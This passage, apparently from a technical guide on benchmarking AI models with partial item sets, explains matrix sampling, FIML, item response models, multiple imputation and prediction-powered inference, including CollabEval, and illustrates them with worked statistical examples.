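Partial questionnaires always gave more precise estimates of means than giving the whole questionnaire to fewer people. Their estimates of regression coefficients were imprecise, and stronger correlations hardly helped. By Rhemtulla and colleagues' formula for statistical power, a test of a coefficient with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full data would have a 63% chance with fewer people and a 38% chance with partial questionnaires. Giving the whole questionnaire to 30% of the people raised the efficiency of the coefficients only from 0.35 to almost 0.50.

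The figures for latent traits come from designs that spread each trait's questions over all the sets, as Rhemtulla and Hancock recommend. Keeping a trait's questions in one set gave more precise estimates of how well each question measures the trait.

When each row of the data is a model, the poor result for regression applies to a lab that wants to predict an expensive benchmark from cheap ones. The lab should put the cheap benchmarks in X and run them on every model. The favourable results for latent traits help the lab little because they assume large samples.

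With items as rows, the column means are the models' accuracies, and "fewer people" becomes fewer items, which all the models run. The result for means then favours giving models different items, but it doesn't carry over to differences between models. Suppose three models can each run 2,000 items. The lab can give them all the same 2,000, or spread the answers over 3,000 items and give each item to two of the three. At 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the same likelihood gives these errors for generalized accuracy, in percentage points:

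| | Same 2,000 items for all | 3,000 items, two models on each |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Difference between two models | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three models | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Without FIML, the error of the difference in the second design would be 1.25 points. FIML removes about half of the disadvantage, but the common form is still better for choosing between models.

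Rhemtulla and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the number of answers and show how to adjust for other prices. If a full questionnaire costs twice as much per person as a partial one, partial questionnaires give more precision for the money, even for regression coefficients that involve X. For AI models, the proportional assumption suits short questions that the lab sends to a model one at a time. Tasks that need their own software environment shift the balance towards the common form. If an environment costs $8 to set up and $1 for each run, giving 2,000 tasks to all three models costs $22,000. For the same money, the lab could give each of 2,200 tasks to two models, but the error of one model's score would rise from 1.02 points to 1.14.

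## Scoring with an item response model

An item response model replaces FIML's straight lines with an S-shaped curve, which suits right-or-wrong scores better. The analyst needs to know the difficulty of every item to use it, and few labs have tested enough AI models to measure this.

### The one- and two-parameter models

In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model, the probability that AI model *i* solves item *j* is

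*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))).

Ability *θ* and difficulty *δ* are on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds the item's sharpness, *a*, which is called its discrimination:

*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))).

This formula is equivalent to that of Qu and colleagues, whose easiness *b* equals −*aδ*. As ability rises from half a unit below an item's difficulty to half a unit above it, the chance of success rises from 38% to 62% if *a* is 1, and from 27% to 73% if *a* is 2. A three-parameter model (3PL) also sets a minimum chance of success for each item, because even a weak AI model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

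### Two AI models on one scale

Suppose AI model P answers 100 easy items with difficulty −1 and gets 73 right, and AI model Q answers 100 hard items with difficulty +1 and gets 50 right. Under the 1PL, Q is the stronger model despite its lower percentage. A 73% success rate puts P one unit above the difficulty of its items, at an ability of 0, while a 50% success rate puts Q level with its items, at an ability of 1. The standard errors of the abilities are 0.23 and 0.20, so the one-unit gap is more than three times its own standard error of 0.30.

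Real forms mix items of different difficulty, and the analyst then looks for the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

∑ *a*ⱼ*y*ⱼ = ∑ *a*ⱼ*P*ⱼ(*θ*),

where *y*ⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both sums run over the items on the form. In the 1PL every *a* is 1, so the best ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. In the 2PL, success on an item with high discrimination counts for more. The standard error of the ability is 1/√(∑ *a*ⱼ²*P*ⱼ(1 − *P*ⱼ)).

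### From ability back to a battery score

To turn an ability into a percentage, the analyst calculates the chance of success on every item in the battery and takes the average. If half the items have difficulty −1 and half have +1, P's expected score is (73 + 27)/2, or 50%, and Q's is (88 + 50)/2, or 69%. Averaging the difficulties instead of the probabilities would overstate Q's score, because Q has a 73% chance of success on an item of average difficulty, 0.

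To estimate accuracy on the fixed battery, the lab adds the observed number of successes on the form to the expected number on the other items, then divides by the number of items in the battery.

If the item difficulties are known, an item response model improves precision about as much as FIML does. Take an AI model with 70% accuracy that runs 2,000 of 10,000 items, and suppose difficulty explains a third of the variance in its item scores. The standard error falls from 0.92 to 0.75 percentage points, as it would with FIML using a reference model whose scores explained a third of the variance.

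Another advantage of the 1PL is that its expected number of successes on the form always equals the actual number. So if the form is a large random draw from the battery, the expected score on the whole battery will be about right even if the curve fits badly. With the 2PL, a bad fit can make that score wrong because the model weights answers by discrimination.

### Marginal maximum likelihood

So far the item parameters have been given. To estimate them, the analyst has to deal with the abilities, which are also unknown. Qu and colleagues estimate both at once by treating each ability as one more unknown number. When forms are short, errors in the abilities then distort the item parameters. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by assuming that abilities follow some distribution *φ*, usually a normal curve, and averaging over it:

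*L* = ∏ᵢ ∫ [∏ⱼ *f*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *θ*)] *φ*(*θ*) d*θ*.

Here *f* is *P*ᵢⱼ for a correct answer and 1 − *P*ᵢⱼ for a wrong one. The inner product covers only the items that AI model *i* answered, so this is FIML for right-or-wrong data and is valid under the same conditions. It is a full-information method because it uses each AI model's whole pattern of answers, whereas some older methods use only the correlations between pairs of items.

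The usual way to maximise *L* is again the EM algorithm:

1. Start with a guess at every item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. For each AI model, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given its answers and the current item parameters. A grid of a few dozen levels is enough.
3. For each item, add up these probabilities to get the expected number of AI models at each level that tried the item and the expected number that solved it. Fit the item's curve to those numbers.
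4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters stop changing.

The last round of step 2 also gives each AI model's score, which is the average of its probable abilities, called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate.

### Calibration

Estimating the item parameters, called calibration, is the main obstacle for AI labs. If 14 AI models each run 2,000 of 10,000 items, the average item gets 2.8 answers with which to estimate its two 2PL parameters.

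Even in the 1PL, an item difficulty estimated from *m* answers has a standard error of at least 2/√*m*. With three answers this is 1.15, large enough to confuse an item that an average AI model solves 73% of the time with one that it solves half the time. If all 14 AI models ran every item, the error would still be at least 0.53. When every AI model that runs an item gets the same result, the difficulty has no finite estimate. With three AI models that each have a 70% chance of solving the item, this happens 37% of the time.

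Schools have the opposite problem, as the full results of Gonzalez and Rutkowski's simulation of 4,000 students and 56 items make clear. They used the 2PL and marginal maximum likelihood, and these are the averages over 100 simulations:

| Items per student | Answers per item | Ability: correlation with truth | Ability: standard deviation (true value 0.994) | Difficulty: correlation with truth | Discrimination: correlation with truth |
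|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 570 | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| 16 | about 1,150 | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| 24 | about 1,700 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| 56 | 4,000 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

Cutting the answers to a seventh hardly affected the difficulty estimates, because each item still had 570 answers. The students' ability estimates became much less precise. The typical error for a student of average ability rose from about 0.18 with 56 items to between 0.40 and 0.50 with eight. An AI model that runs 2,000 items has a very precise ability estimate, but the items have too few answers. In the synthetic tests of Qu and colleagues, adding items likewise improved the ability estimates but barely improved the item estimates, and adding AI models did the reverse.

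Labs therefore have to take item parameters from archives of earlier results. With the 2,211 AI models of Qu and colleagues, the smallest possible error in an item's difficulty would be 0.04. Many archives are smaller. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 open AI models on translated benchmarks. To check their estimates, they split the AI models into two halves of 51 and calibrated each half separately. The correlation between the two sets of discriminations averaged 0.61 and was only 0.42 in one split. The average implies a correlation of only about 0.78 with the true discriminations, compared with 0.94 in the sparsest school design, although they describe the agreement as strong. With 50 or 100 earlier AI models, the 1PL is the safer choice.

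Imprecise difficulty estimates harm a total score less than a claim about one item, because their errors mostly cancel over a long form. If *m* reference models of similar strength to the target have run the whole battery, noise in the difficulty estimates multiplies the variance of a 1PL battery score by roughly 1 + 1/*m*. With ten reference models, the error in the example above would rise from 0.75 points to 0.78.

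A lab with no archive can swap the table's rows and columns, as with FIML. It then assumes that the item difficulties follow a normal distribution, averages over them, and estimates only the 14 models' abilities and the spread of the difficulties. This gives usable scores but doesn't estimate the difficulty of individual items.

### Linking one calibration to another

An ability scale has no natural zero. Most software sets the average ability of the AI models in the calibration to zero, so the same item looks easier when the AI models are stronger. To compare results from two calibrations, the analyst needs items or AI models that appear in both.

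Suppose a lab calibrates its battery in January and again in December with stronger AI models, and 300 items are in both rounds. If these items have an average difficulty of 0.2 in January and −0.3 in December, the lab adds 0.5 to every December ability and difficulty. In the 2PL, the unit of the scale can change too, so the lab first divides the standard deviation of the common items' difficulties in January by the one in December. It multiplies the December abilities and difficulties by this ratio and divides the December discriminations by it.

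The alternative is to keep the January parameters and use them to score each new AI model. This is simpler and suits a lab with only a few new AI models, as long as the old parameters are still accurate.

### Where the software fails

Qu and colleagues tested how missing answers affect the accuracy of several programs. They generated results for 1,000 AI models on 1,000 items and removed up to 80% of them at random. Their own method, two general-purpose optimisers and mirt, the standard R package for item response models, were about equally accurate. All four became less accurate as the share of missing answers grew. A fifth program, py-irt, was clearly less accurate than the others. Dhar and colleagues also had trouble with py-irt. Its discrimination estimates were almost unrelated to those from their own code, though its 1PL difficulty estimates agreed well.

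In a second test, the chance of a gap increased with the item's and the AI model's positions in the table. Qu and colleagues describe this pattern as data missing at random (MAR), and the results were similar. It was an easy version of MAR because they had drawn the abilities and difficulties without regard to position, so the gaps were unrelated to the scores. A harder test would have hidden more of the answers given by AI models that did badly on other items.

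In a third test, they hid every wrong answer to some of the items, which made the data missing not at random (MNAR). The mirt package failed every time, because when an item has only correct answers, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difficulty falls, and there is no best value. The new method did return results, and Qu and colleagues report that it ranked the AI models well and recovered the underlying scores accurately. But no one can tell from correct answers alone how many wrong ones are missing, so the estimates for those items must depend on where the algorithm starts and stops. The best fit to such data is that every AI model solves these items, which would inflate every battery score and leave the ranking intact. A program that stops with an error may therefore be safer for a lab.

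Missing answers caused only some of the failures. On complete leaderboard data for 2,211 AI models, mirt worked on the two smallest benchmarks (541 and 756 items) but failed on the other four (1,192 to 12,032 items). Qu and colleagues attribute these failures to items that nearly every AI model solves or fails and to pairs of items with almost identical results. Their own method worked on all six benchmarks and was at least 41 times as fast as the quickest alternative.

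However, it was not perfectly stable. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the abilities estimated from different starting values had an average correlation of 0.92 over 50 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Figures like these would arise if 48 repetitions agreed almost perfectly and two ranked the AI models nearly backwards. A lab should therefore fit the data from several starting points and check that abilities rise with percentage correct.

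### How uncertain the rankings are

Even complete data may not show which AI model is best. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, analysed 5,055 AI models that all answered the same 858 items from six benchmarks. They fitted three abilities, which they called quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance, and calculated a range of plausible ranks for each model. The ranges for the top five models on each ability all included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

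The ranges are so wide partly because they all have to be correct at once, across almost 13 million pairs of AI models. They are also wider than necessary, since in simulations where the target was for all the ranges to be correct in 95% of runs, they were all correct in 100%. A lab choosing between three candidates has only three pairs to compare, so it can draw much firmer conclusions from the same answers.

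In the simulations with 2,000 AI models and 1,500 items, the average range widened from 438 places when 90% of the cells were full to 590 when half were full and 1,444 when only 10% were. At 10%, the method's margins of error for the missing cells were also too narrow. They were meant to cover all the missing cells in 95% of runs but did so in only 79.5%. A lab that fills only a tenth of its table would therefore need to check such margins before relying on them.

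### Shrinkage towards the average

An EAP estimate combines an AI model's answers with the assumed distribution of abilities, which pulls the estimate towards the average. The pull depends on the reliability, which is the variance of true ability divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. With a reliability of 0.8, an AI model two standard deviations above the average gets a score 1.6 standard deviations above it.

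von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, illustrate this with basketball. Players at school A make 50% of their free throws on average and players at school B make 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points at each school. If a player from school A makes seven throws out of ten, the best estimate of that player's long-run success rate is 55.7%. For a player from school B with the same result, it is 70%.

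These estimates have the smallest average error, but they would be unfair as marks. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it let the developer's earlier results influence a new model's score. Shrinkage is also a particular problem for a new flagship, because the flagship is probably much better than the average model in the archive and shrinkage will nearly always understate its ability.

The remedy is to use the maximum likelihood ability, which is not pulled towards the average, or to run enough items. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the average item provides 0.14 units of information, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 29 items. With 2,000 items the reliability is 0.996, and the score of 2 becomes 1.99. With 13 tasks from a small benchmark it becomes 1.29. On such short forms, however, maximum likelihood gives an infinite ability to an AI model that solves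 all 13 tasks. Warm's weighted version, which von Davier and colleagues include in their comparison, gives a finite one.

### Several abilities on one scale

The 1PL and 2PL both assume that an AI model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports large exceptions in the results of 1,348 AI models on BBH, a set of 5,761 reasoning items. A version of the small model Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was correct. Phi solved 92% of the questions about the order of adjectives and 22% of those about geometric shapes, while DeepSeek solved 56% of each.

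When an AI model is better at one subject than another, its score depends on the mix of items on its form. Suppose all the items in a battery have difficulty 0, half are coding and half are mathematics, and a model solves 73% of the coding items and 27% of the mathematics items. Its accuracy would be 50% on the whole battery but 59% on a form with 70% coding items. The 1PL would not correct this difference, because it adjusts only for item difficulty and these items are equally difficult.

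Giving every form the right share of each benchmark solves the problem for the 1PL, but not for the 2PL. Suppose a form is half coding items with a discrimination of 2 and half mathematics items with a discrimination of 1. The coding results then count twice as much as the mathematics results. The best-fitting ability is 0.19, and the expected battery score is 57% instead of 50%. Adding more items would not remove this bias. A lab can avoid it by using the 1PL, by fitting a separate scale to each benchmark and combining the scores with fixed weights, or by subtracting the average amount by which the predictions exceed the actual results on the form.

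The lab may need to match forms on more than topic. On a BBH task about who is lying, one AI model solved all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another did the reverse. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. A form with too many "Yes" answers would favour some AI models, so the lab should also balance the correct answers.

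If the archive is large, another option is to add more ability dimensions to the statistical model. Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the answers from 100 of the AI models and predicted them with and without two extra dimensions, after allowing for the task and the correct answer. The extra dimensions improved the predictions in all ten trials. A lab with a few dozen reference models could not estimate these dimensions well.

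### Item parameters that no longer hold

Items can become easier for new AI models because answers have leaked into training data or developers have trained for that kind of task. Archives also contain mostly open models, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the leading closed models.

If the forms are random and the lab uses the 1PL, outdated difficulties reduce the precision of the battery score but cause little bias, because each form contains, on average, the same proportion of changed items as the battery. They are a bigger problem for comparisons of ability over time. If leaks made every item one unit easier for a new AI model, its estimated ability would be one unit too high, and the lab could not identify the cause from the model's answers. Recalibrating with recent reference models helps only if those models have not seen the answers. New items that no developer has seen are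 a better check.

Translating a benchmark can easily change its item parameters. Dhar and colleagues studied 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They compared each item's difficulty with its difficulty in English, after allowing for the fact that some languages are harder overall. On average, difficulty changed significantly for 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions. For MMLU, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average correlation between languages for item discriminations was only about 0.1. A lab that translates a benchmark should therefore recalibrate it, and one that changes the prompt or answer format should at least check whether the item parameters still hold.

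The same study might seem to show that item response models with more parameters overpredict MMLU scores. For each item response model, Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the items that provided the most information about an AI model of average ability, and compared accuracy on that half with accuracy on the full set. The half chosen with the 1PL gave scores about 6 points too low. The half chosen with the 2PL gave scores 8 points too high, or 10 points too high for AI models left out of the calibration. For those left-out models, the half chosen with the 3PL gave scores 18 points too high.

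These figures are percentages correct on deliberately selected items, not scores from an item response model. The items with high discrimination happened to be ones that these AI models mostly solved, so keeping them raised the percentage. Random forms would not have this bias. Percentage correct can therefore mislead when items are chosen for their information, as they are in adaptive tests. The selection didn't reliably improve the rankings either. The half chosen by the 3PL ranked AI models not used in the calibration about as well as a random half did.

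### Plausible values

School surveys have to describe groups of students, but they measure each student's ability only roughly. EAP estimates are unsuitable for this because shrinkage makes the students look too much alike. In Gonzalez and Rutkowski's simulation, this shrinkage lowered the standard deviation of ability to 0.872 with eight items per student. Raw scores exaggerate the differences between students because they also reflect luck.

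Surveys therefore use plausible values. For each student, the statistician works out how probable each level of ability is, given the student's answers and background, and draws several values, usually five, at random from that distribution. This is a form of multiple imputation in which the missing quantity is ability. The analyst calculates a result, such as a group's average, once with each set of draws and then averages the results. Averaging each student's five values first would bring back most of the shrinkage.

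In the basketball example, about 16% of players at school A have a long-run success rate above 60%. After ten throws each, about 30% would have a raw score above 60% by a normal approximation, but only about 3% would have an EAP estimate that high. Plausible values give the correct 16%, because the random draws restore the variation that shrinkage removes.

The same randomness is a disadvantage when scoring an individual. The squared error of a single plausible value is on average twice that of the EAP estimate, and another draw would give the same student a different score. Plausible values also depend on the student's group, like the estimates for the two schools. AI researchers could use plausible values to estimate what share of a year's open models exceed some level of ability, if they have given short forms to hundreds of models. For a decision about one AI model, a lab should use the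 model's maximum likelihood ability estimate or expected battery score, with a standard error.

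## Filling in missing scores and correcting the result

FIML and item response models can score a model without completing the response matrix. Some labs still want a complete table to publish or to analyse with ordinary software, so they have to predict the missing scores. They can do this with a regression on reference models, an item response model or an AI system that reads the question. They then have to keep prediction errors from distorting the final score and its margin of error.

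### Filling each gap once

Single imputation fills each empty cell with one predicted score and treats it as a real answer, which can bias the result. If a model ran *n* of the battery's *N* items and the predictions for the rest are *d* points too high on average, the completed score will be (1 − *n*/*N*)*d* points too high. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) derives this formula. If a model ran 2,000 of 10,000 items and the predictions are 5 points too high on average, its score will be 4 points too high. The plain percentage correct on the 2,000 items has a standard error of only 0.92 points, so it would have been better to leave the cells empty.

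Single imputation also makes the margin of error too small. In the simplest method, called mean substitution, the lab fills every gap with the model's average on its form. A model that scores 70% on its 2,000 items still scores 70% after the lab fills in the other 8,000. But the filled cells don't vary, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.20 points, a fifth of the correct 1.02 points for generalized accuracy.

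Little and colleagues describe a partial remedy, adding random noise to each prediction. For right-or-wrong items, the lab would fill each gap at random, with a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 0. The scores then vary as much as real ones, but the formula is still based on 10,000 answers and gives an error of 0.46 points. The true error is 1.10, slightly worse than without imputation, because the random draws add noise.

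### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation repeats the random filling and uses the differences between the completed tables to measure the uncertainty. The lab follows these steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the observed scores.
2. Draw the parameters of that model at random from the values that are plausible given the data.
3. Use those parameters to draw a score for every empty cell.
4. Compute the target model's accuracy and its squared standard error from the completed table, as if every score were real.
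5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *m* completed tables.

Rubin's rules combine the results. The final score is the average of the *m* accuracies. The within-variance, *U*, is the average of the *m* squared standard errors. The between-variance, *B*, measures how much the accuracies differ from one table to another:

*B* = ∑ (*Q*ₗ − *Q̄*)² / (*m* − 1),

where *Q*ₗ is the accuracy in table *l* and *Q̄* is the average. The total variance is

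*T* = *U* + *B* + *B*/*m*.

*Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of an online textbook, explains the three terms. *U* arises because the battery is only a sample of possible items, *B* because some scores are missing, and *B*/*m* because the lab made a limited number of tables.

Suppose 20 tables give a within-variance of 0.64 and a between-variance of 0.36, in squared percentage points. The total variance is the sum of these plus the between-variance divided by 20, or 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.018 = 1.018, so the standard error is 1.01 points. Ignoring the between-variance would give a standard error of 0.80 points and make the interval about a fifth too narrow. With only three tables, the standard error would be 1.06 points. Analysts used to make three to ten tables, but the textbook now recommends more, such as 50, and Little and colleagues give a range of 20 to 100.

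Step 2 is easy to leave out, but without it the margin of error is too small. Suppose a lab has no reference models and knows only that the target model solved 70% of 2,000 items. In step 2 the lab draws a plausible accuracy, which varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.02 points, and in step 3 it draws the 8,000 missing answers with that accuracy. Over many tables *U* is 0.21 and *B* is 0.84. The total of 1.05 gives a standard error of 1.02 points, the same as for plain percentage correct. The two should match, because without reference models multiple imputation has no information to add. If the lab skipped step 2 and used exactly 70% each time, *B* would fall to 0.17 and the standard error to 0.61 points.

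A lab that asks a language model to fill in missing scores can make the same mistake. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated draws from a language model are not proper multiple imputation, because the variation between them need not reflect the full uncertainty about the missing values. An AI system asked 20 times whether the target would solve an item may give the same wrong answer each time, so consistent guesses aren't evidence of a small error.

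In the example without reference models, 80% of the total variance comes from the missing scores. According to the textbook, once this share passes about half, the imputation model has more influence on the result than the analysis of the completed tables. The share will often be that high under matrix sampling, so the lab has to choose the imputation model carefully.

### When the battery is the whole population

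If a model always gives the same answer to the same item, a complete table shows its fixed-battery accuracy exactly. The within-variance is then zero, and all the uncertainty comes from differences between the imputations. For this case, Vink and van Buuren (2014), in *Pooling multiple imputations when the sample happens to be the population*, give the rule *T* = *B* + *B*/*m*. In the example above, *B* is 0.84, so with many tables the standard error is 0.92 points, the same as the sampling formula gives for fixed-battery accuracy. Software that applies the usual rules would report 1.02 points.

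Vink and van Buuren tested both rules on an invented population of 1,000 people. They deleted between 10% and 95% of the values of two variables at random, made five imputations and repeated the process 10,000 times. With 10% of the values missing, the usual rule's 95% intervals were more than twice as wide as necessary and contained the true average every time. With 80% missing, the two rules gave almost the same intervals, which contained the true average about 95% of the time. So the choice of rule matters most for a lab that runs nearly the whole battery.

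The number of tables matters more here than under the usual rules because the interval has to use a *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is wide when *m* is small. With *B* at 0.84, the 95% interval is ±2.8 points with five tables, ±2.0 with 20 and ±1.9 with 50.

When answers vary from run to run, the within-variance *U* is no longer zero, because even a complete table would contain only one run of each item, which could be lucky or unlucky. If a third of the variance lies between runs, *U* is 0.07, compared with 0.21 under the usual rules.

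### What the imputation model has to contain

An imputation model has to include every variable and relationship that the later analysis will use. Suppose a target model solves 80% of items with short prompts and 60% of items with long ones, and the lab imputes 80% of the model's scores without using prompt length. The imputed scores average 70% for both kinds of item. The overall accuracy is still right, but the gap between short and long prompts shrinks from 20 points to 4.

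Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If the lab fills in the missing scores of two similar models separately, those scores will agree less often than real ones would, and the models will look less alike than they are.

The textbook therefore distinguishes imputations by their scope. A lab that publishes a completed table for others to analyse needs a broad imputation model that includes benchmark, topic, difficulty and anything else users might study. A lab that only wants one overall score can use a narrow model built for that purpose.

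A good imputation model can't make up for a weak design. One simulation started from the answers of 5,611 US students to the background questionnaire of PISA 2006, which provides 34 measures, such as age and confidence in science. It kept 15 of the measures for everyone and deleted part of the other 19 under three designs. It then filled the gaps either once or five times and used the questionnaire to predict science scores. The last two columns show how many of the regression coefficients had a bias of at most 0.08 standard deviations:

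| Design | Share of the 19 measures missing | Measures that appear together | Filled once | Filled five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forms | 50% | No pair from different blocks | 87% | 90% |
| 19 partially balanced forms | 50% | Every pair, on three to five forms | 93% | 100% |
| Three forms | 33% | Every pair of blocks, on one form | 100% | 100% |

The design made more difference than the imputation method. Correlations between questionnaire measures showed the same pattern, while average science scores were almost identical in all six conditions. The three-form design had an advantage because it deleted less data. The fairest comparison is between the other two designs, which deleted equal amounts. Of these, the partially balanced design did better because, for every pair of measures, at least some students answered both.

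Filling in each gap only once had another drawback. The standard errors for the average science score were smaller than with the full questionnaire, even though the students had supplied less information.

An AI lab faces the same limit. If no model runs both of two blocks, the imputed scores will reflect whatever the imputation model assumes about how the blocks are related.

### Subtracting the average prediction error

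Prediction-powered inference uses predictions without trusting them. The lab predicts the target's score on every item, including the ones it ran. The real answers then show how wrong the predictions are on average, and the lab subtracts that error. If *ŷ*ⱼ is the predicted score on item *j* and *y*ⱼ the real one, the estimate is

(average of *ŷ*ⱼ over all *N* items) − (average of *ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ over the *n* items run).

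Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method under this name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), where they call the correction the rectifier. Mozer shows that for averages the method is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

Suppose the predictions for a target model average 75.0% over the battery and 75.6% over the 2,000 items it ran, but the model solved only 71.0% of those items. The predictions are 4.6 points too high on those items, so the corrected estimate for the battery is 75.0 − 4.6 = 70.4%. Single imputation with the same predictions would give 74.1%.

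Random assignment makes this work. Let *e*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ be the prediction error on item *j*. The lab runs each item with probability *n*/*N*, so the expected value of the average error on the form is

(1/*n*) × ∑ (*n*/*N*) *e*ⱼ = (1/*N*) ∑ *e*ⱼ,

where the sums run over the whole battery. This is the average error over all the items. Adding it to the average prediction gives

(1/*N*) ∑ *ŷ*ⱼ + (1/*N*) ∑ (*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ) = (1/*N*) ∑ *y*ⱼ,

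which is the model's fixed-battery accuracy. Nothing in the argument requires the predictions to be good. If the lab predicted 50% for every item, the predictions would cancel and leave the plain percentage correct. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for the average of a wider population.

Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise. For fixed-battery accuracy, Mozer gives the variance as (1 − *n*/*N*)*S*²/*n*, where *S*² is the variance of the prediction errors, so the correction reduces precision if the errors vary more than the scores themselves. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the lab runs only a small share of the items, the method helps only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the real scores.

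The remedy is to multiply the predictions by a factor *λ*, a step known as power tuning. The estimate becomes

*ȳ*ₙ + *λ*(average *ŷ* over the battery − average *ŷ* over the form),

where *ȳ*ₙ is the plain percentage correct. The best *λ* is the covariance of the real and predicted scores divided by the variance of the predictions, which is the slope of a regression of one on the other. When the predictions are useless, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain percentage.

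Suppose a lab uses the right-or-wrong scores of one reference model as its predictions, and both models have 70% accuracy. With 2,000 of 10,000 items, the standard errors for fixed-battery accuracy, in percentage points, are:

| Correlation between the models | Plain percentage | Correction without tuning | Correction with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
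| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The untuned correction is worse than no correction at a correlation of 0.36, the value implied by Mandujano Reyes's six small models. Tuning adds a little error because the lab has to estimate *λ*. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.02 for 2,000 items but 0.30 for 13 tasks.

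### When the correction fails

The correction relies on a random draw to decide which scores are missing, so crashes that the lab records as missing can bias it, as they can bias FIML. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried, including a plain average of the observed data, gave biased results when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself.

The lab also has to make its predictions from data other than the answers it uses to correct them. A flexible predictor trained on the target's 2,000 answers could memorise them. Its errors on the form, and therefore the correction, would then be zero, and any bias on the other 8,000 items would remain. Song and colleagues call this reuse of data double-dipping. On a set of housing prices, it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

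Cross-fitting avoids the problem without setting any answers aside. The lab splits the target's answers into, say, ten groups and predicts each group with a predictor trained on the other nine. This way, the lab uses every answer for training but never predicts an answer with a predictor that was trained on it.

Finally, each target model needs its own correction. Suppose the predictions overrate model A by 6 points and model B by 2, and the lab subtracts the average error of 4 from both. A's lead over B will then be 4 points too large. Mozer shows that running more items doesn't reduce this bias. New models may well differ in how predictable they are, so a pooled correction can bias the comparison even when each model has run only a few items and pooling looks more stable.

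### CollabEval

CollabEval (Fisch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, July 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the response matrix. It predicts target models' missing scores using only the few scores they have and the scores of reference models. The lab can therefore get a prediction for an item without running the target on it or paying anyone to grade the response.

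The predictions come from low-rank completion, which assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. A target might resemble one reference model on mathematics and another on creative writing, and a handful of its answers can reveal both resemblances. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill every empty cell with the average of that model's observed scores.
2. Find the closest approximation to the table in which each cell is the product of one number for the model and one for the item.
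3. Replace the filled cells with the values from the approximation, and keep the real scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with sums of two, four, eight and then 16 such products, using 16 four times.

Fisch and colleagues cross-fit by dividing the items that the targets ran into ten groups. They hide all the targets' scores on one group, complete the table and record the predictions for that group, then repeat this for the other nine. For an item that a target never ran, they average the ten predictions. They then apply the tuned correction to each target separately.

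They tested the method on five datasets. The last three columns show how much narrower the intervals for a single model's score were, compared with plain percentages or averages, when each target ran half of the items:

| Dataset | Target models | Reference models | Low-rank completion | Neural network | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 17 newest | 204 older | 11.5% | 9.5% | – |
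| MMLU (general knowledge) | 6 | 102 | 10.6% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Attributed QA (answers backed by evidence) | 2 at a time | 19 | 17.3% | 19.1% | – |
| WMT24++ (translation into 55 languages) | 2 at a time | 13 | 12.9% | 12.6% | – |
| SWE-bench (fixing bugs) | 1 or 2 at a time | 10 or 11 | 10.5% | 11.2% | 5.9% |

The 2PL applies only to the two datasets with right-or-wrong scores. Fisch and colleagues chose low-rank completion as their default because the neural network's results varied more between tasks when there were few answers. The simplest pattern, with a single product per cell, already made the intervals 7.6% narrower on average, compared with 12.5% for up to 16 products. The number of groups used in cross-fitting hardly mattered.

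To check the intervals, Fisch and colleagues resampled each dataset 10,000 times and counted how often a 90% interval contained the average over the full dataset. With ten groups and half the items run, the intervals contained it between 89.1% and 90.2% of the time on every dataset. The rate was also close to 90% when the targets ran less than a fifth of the items.

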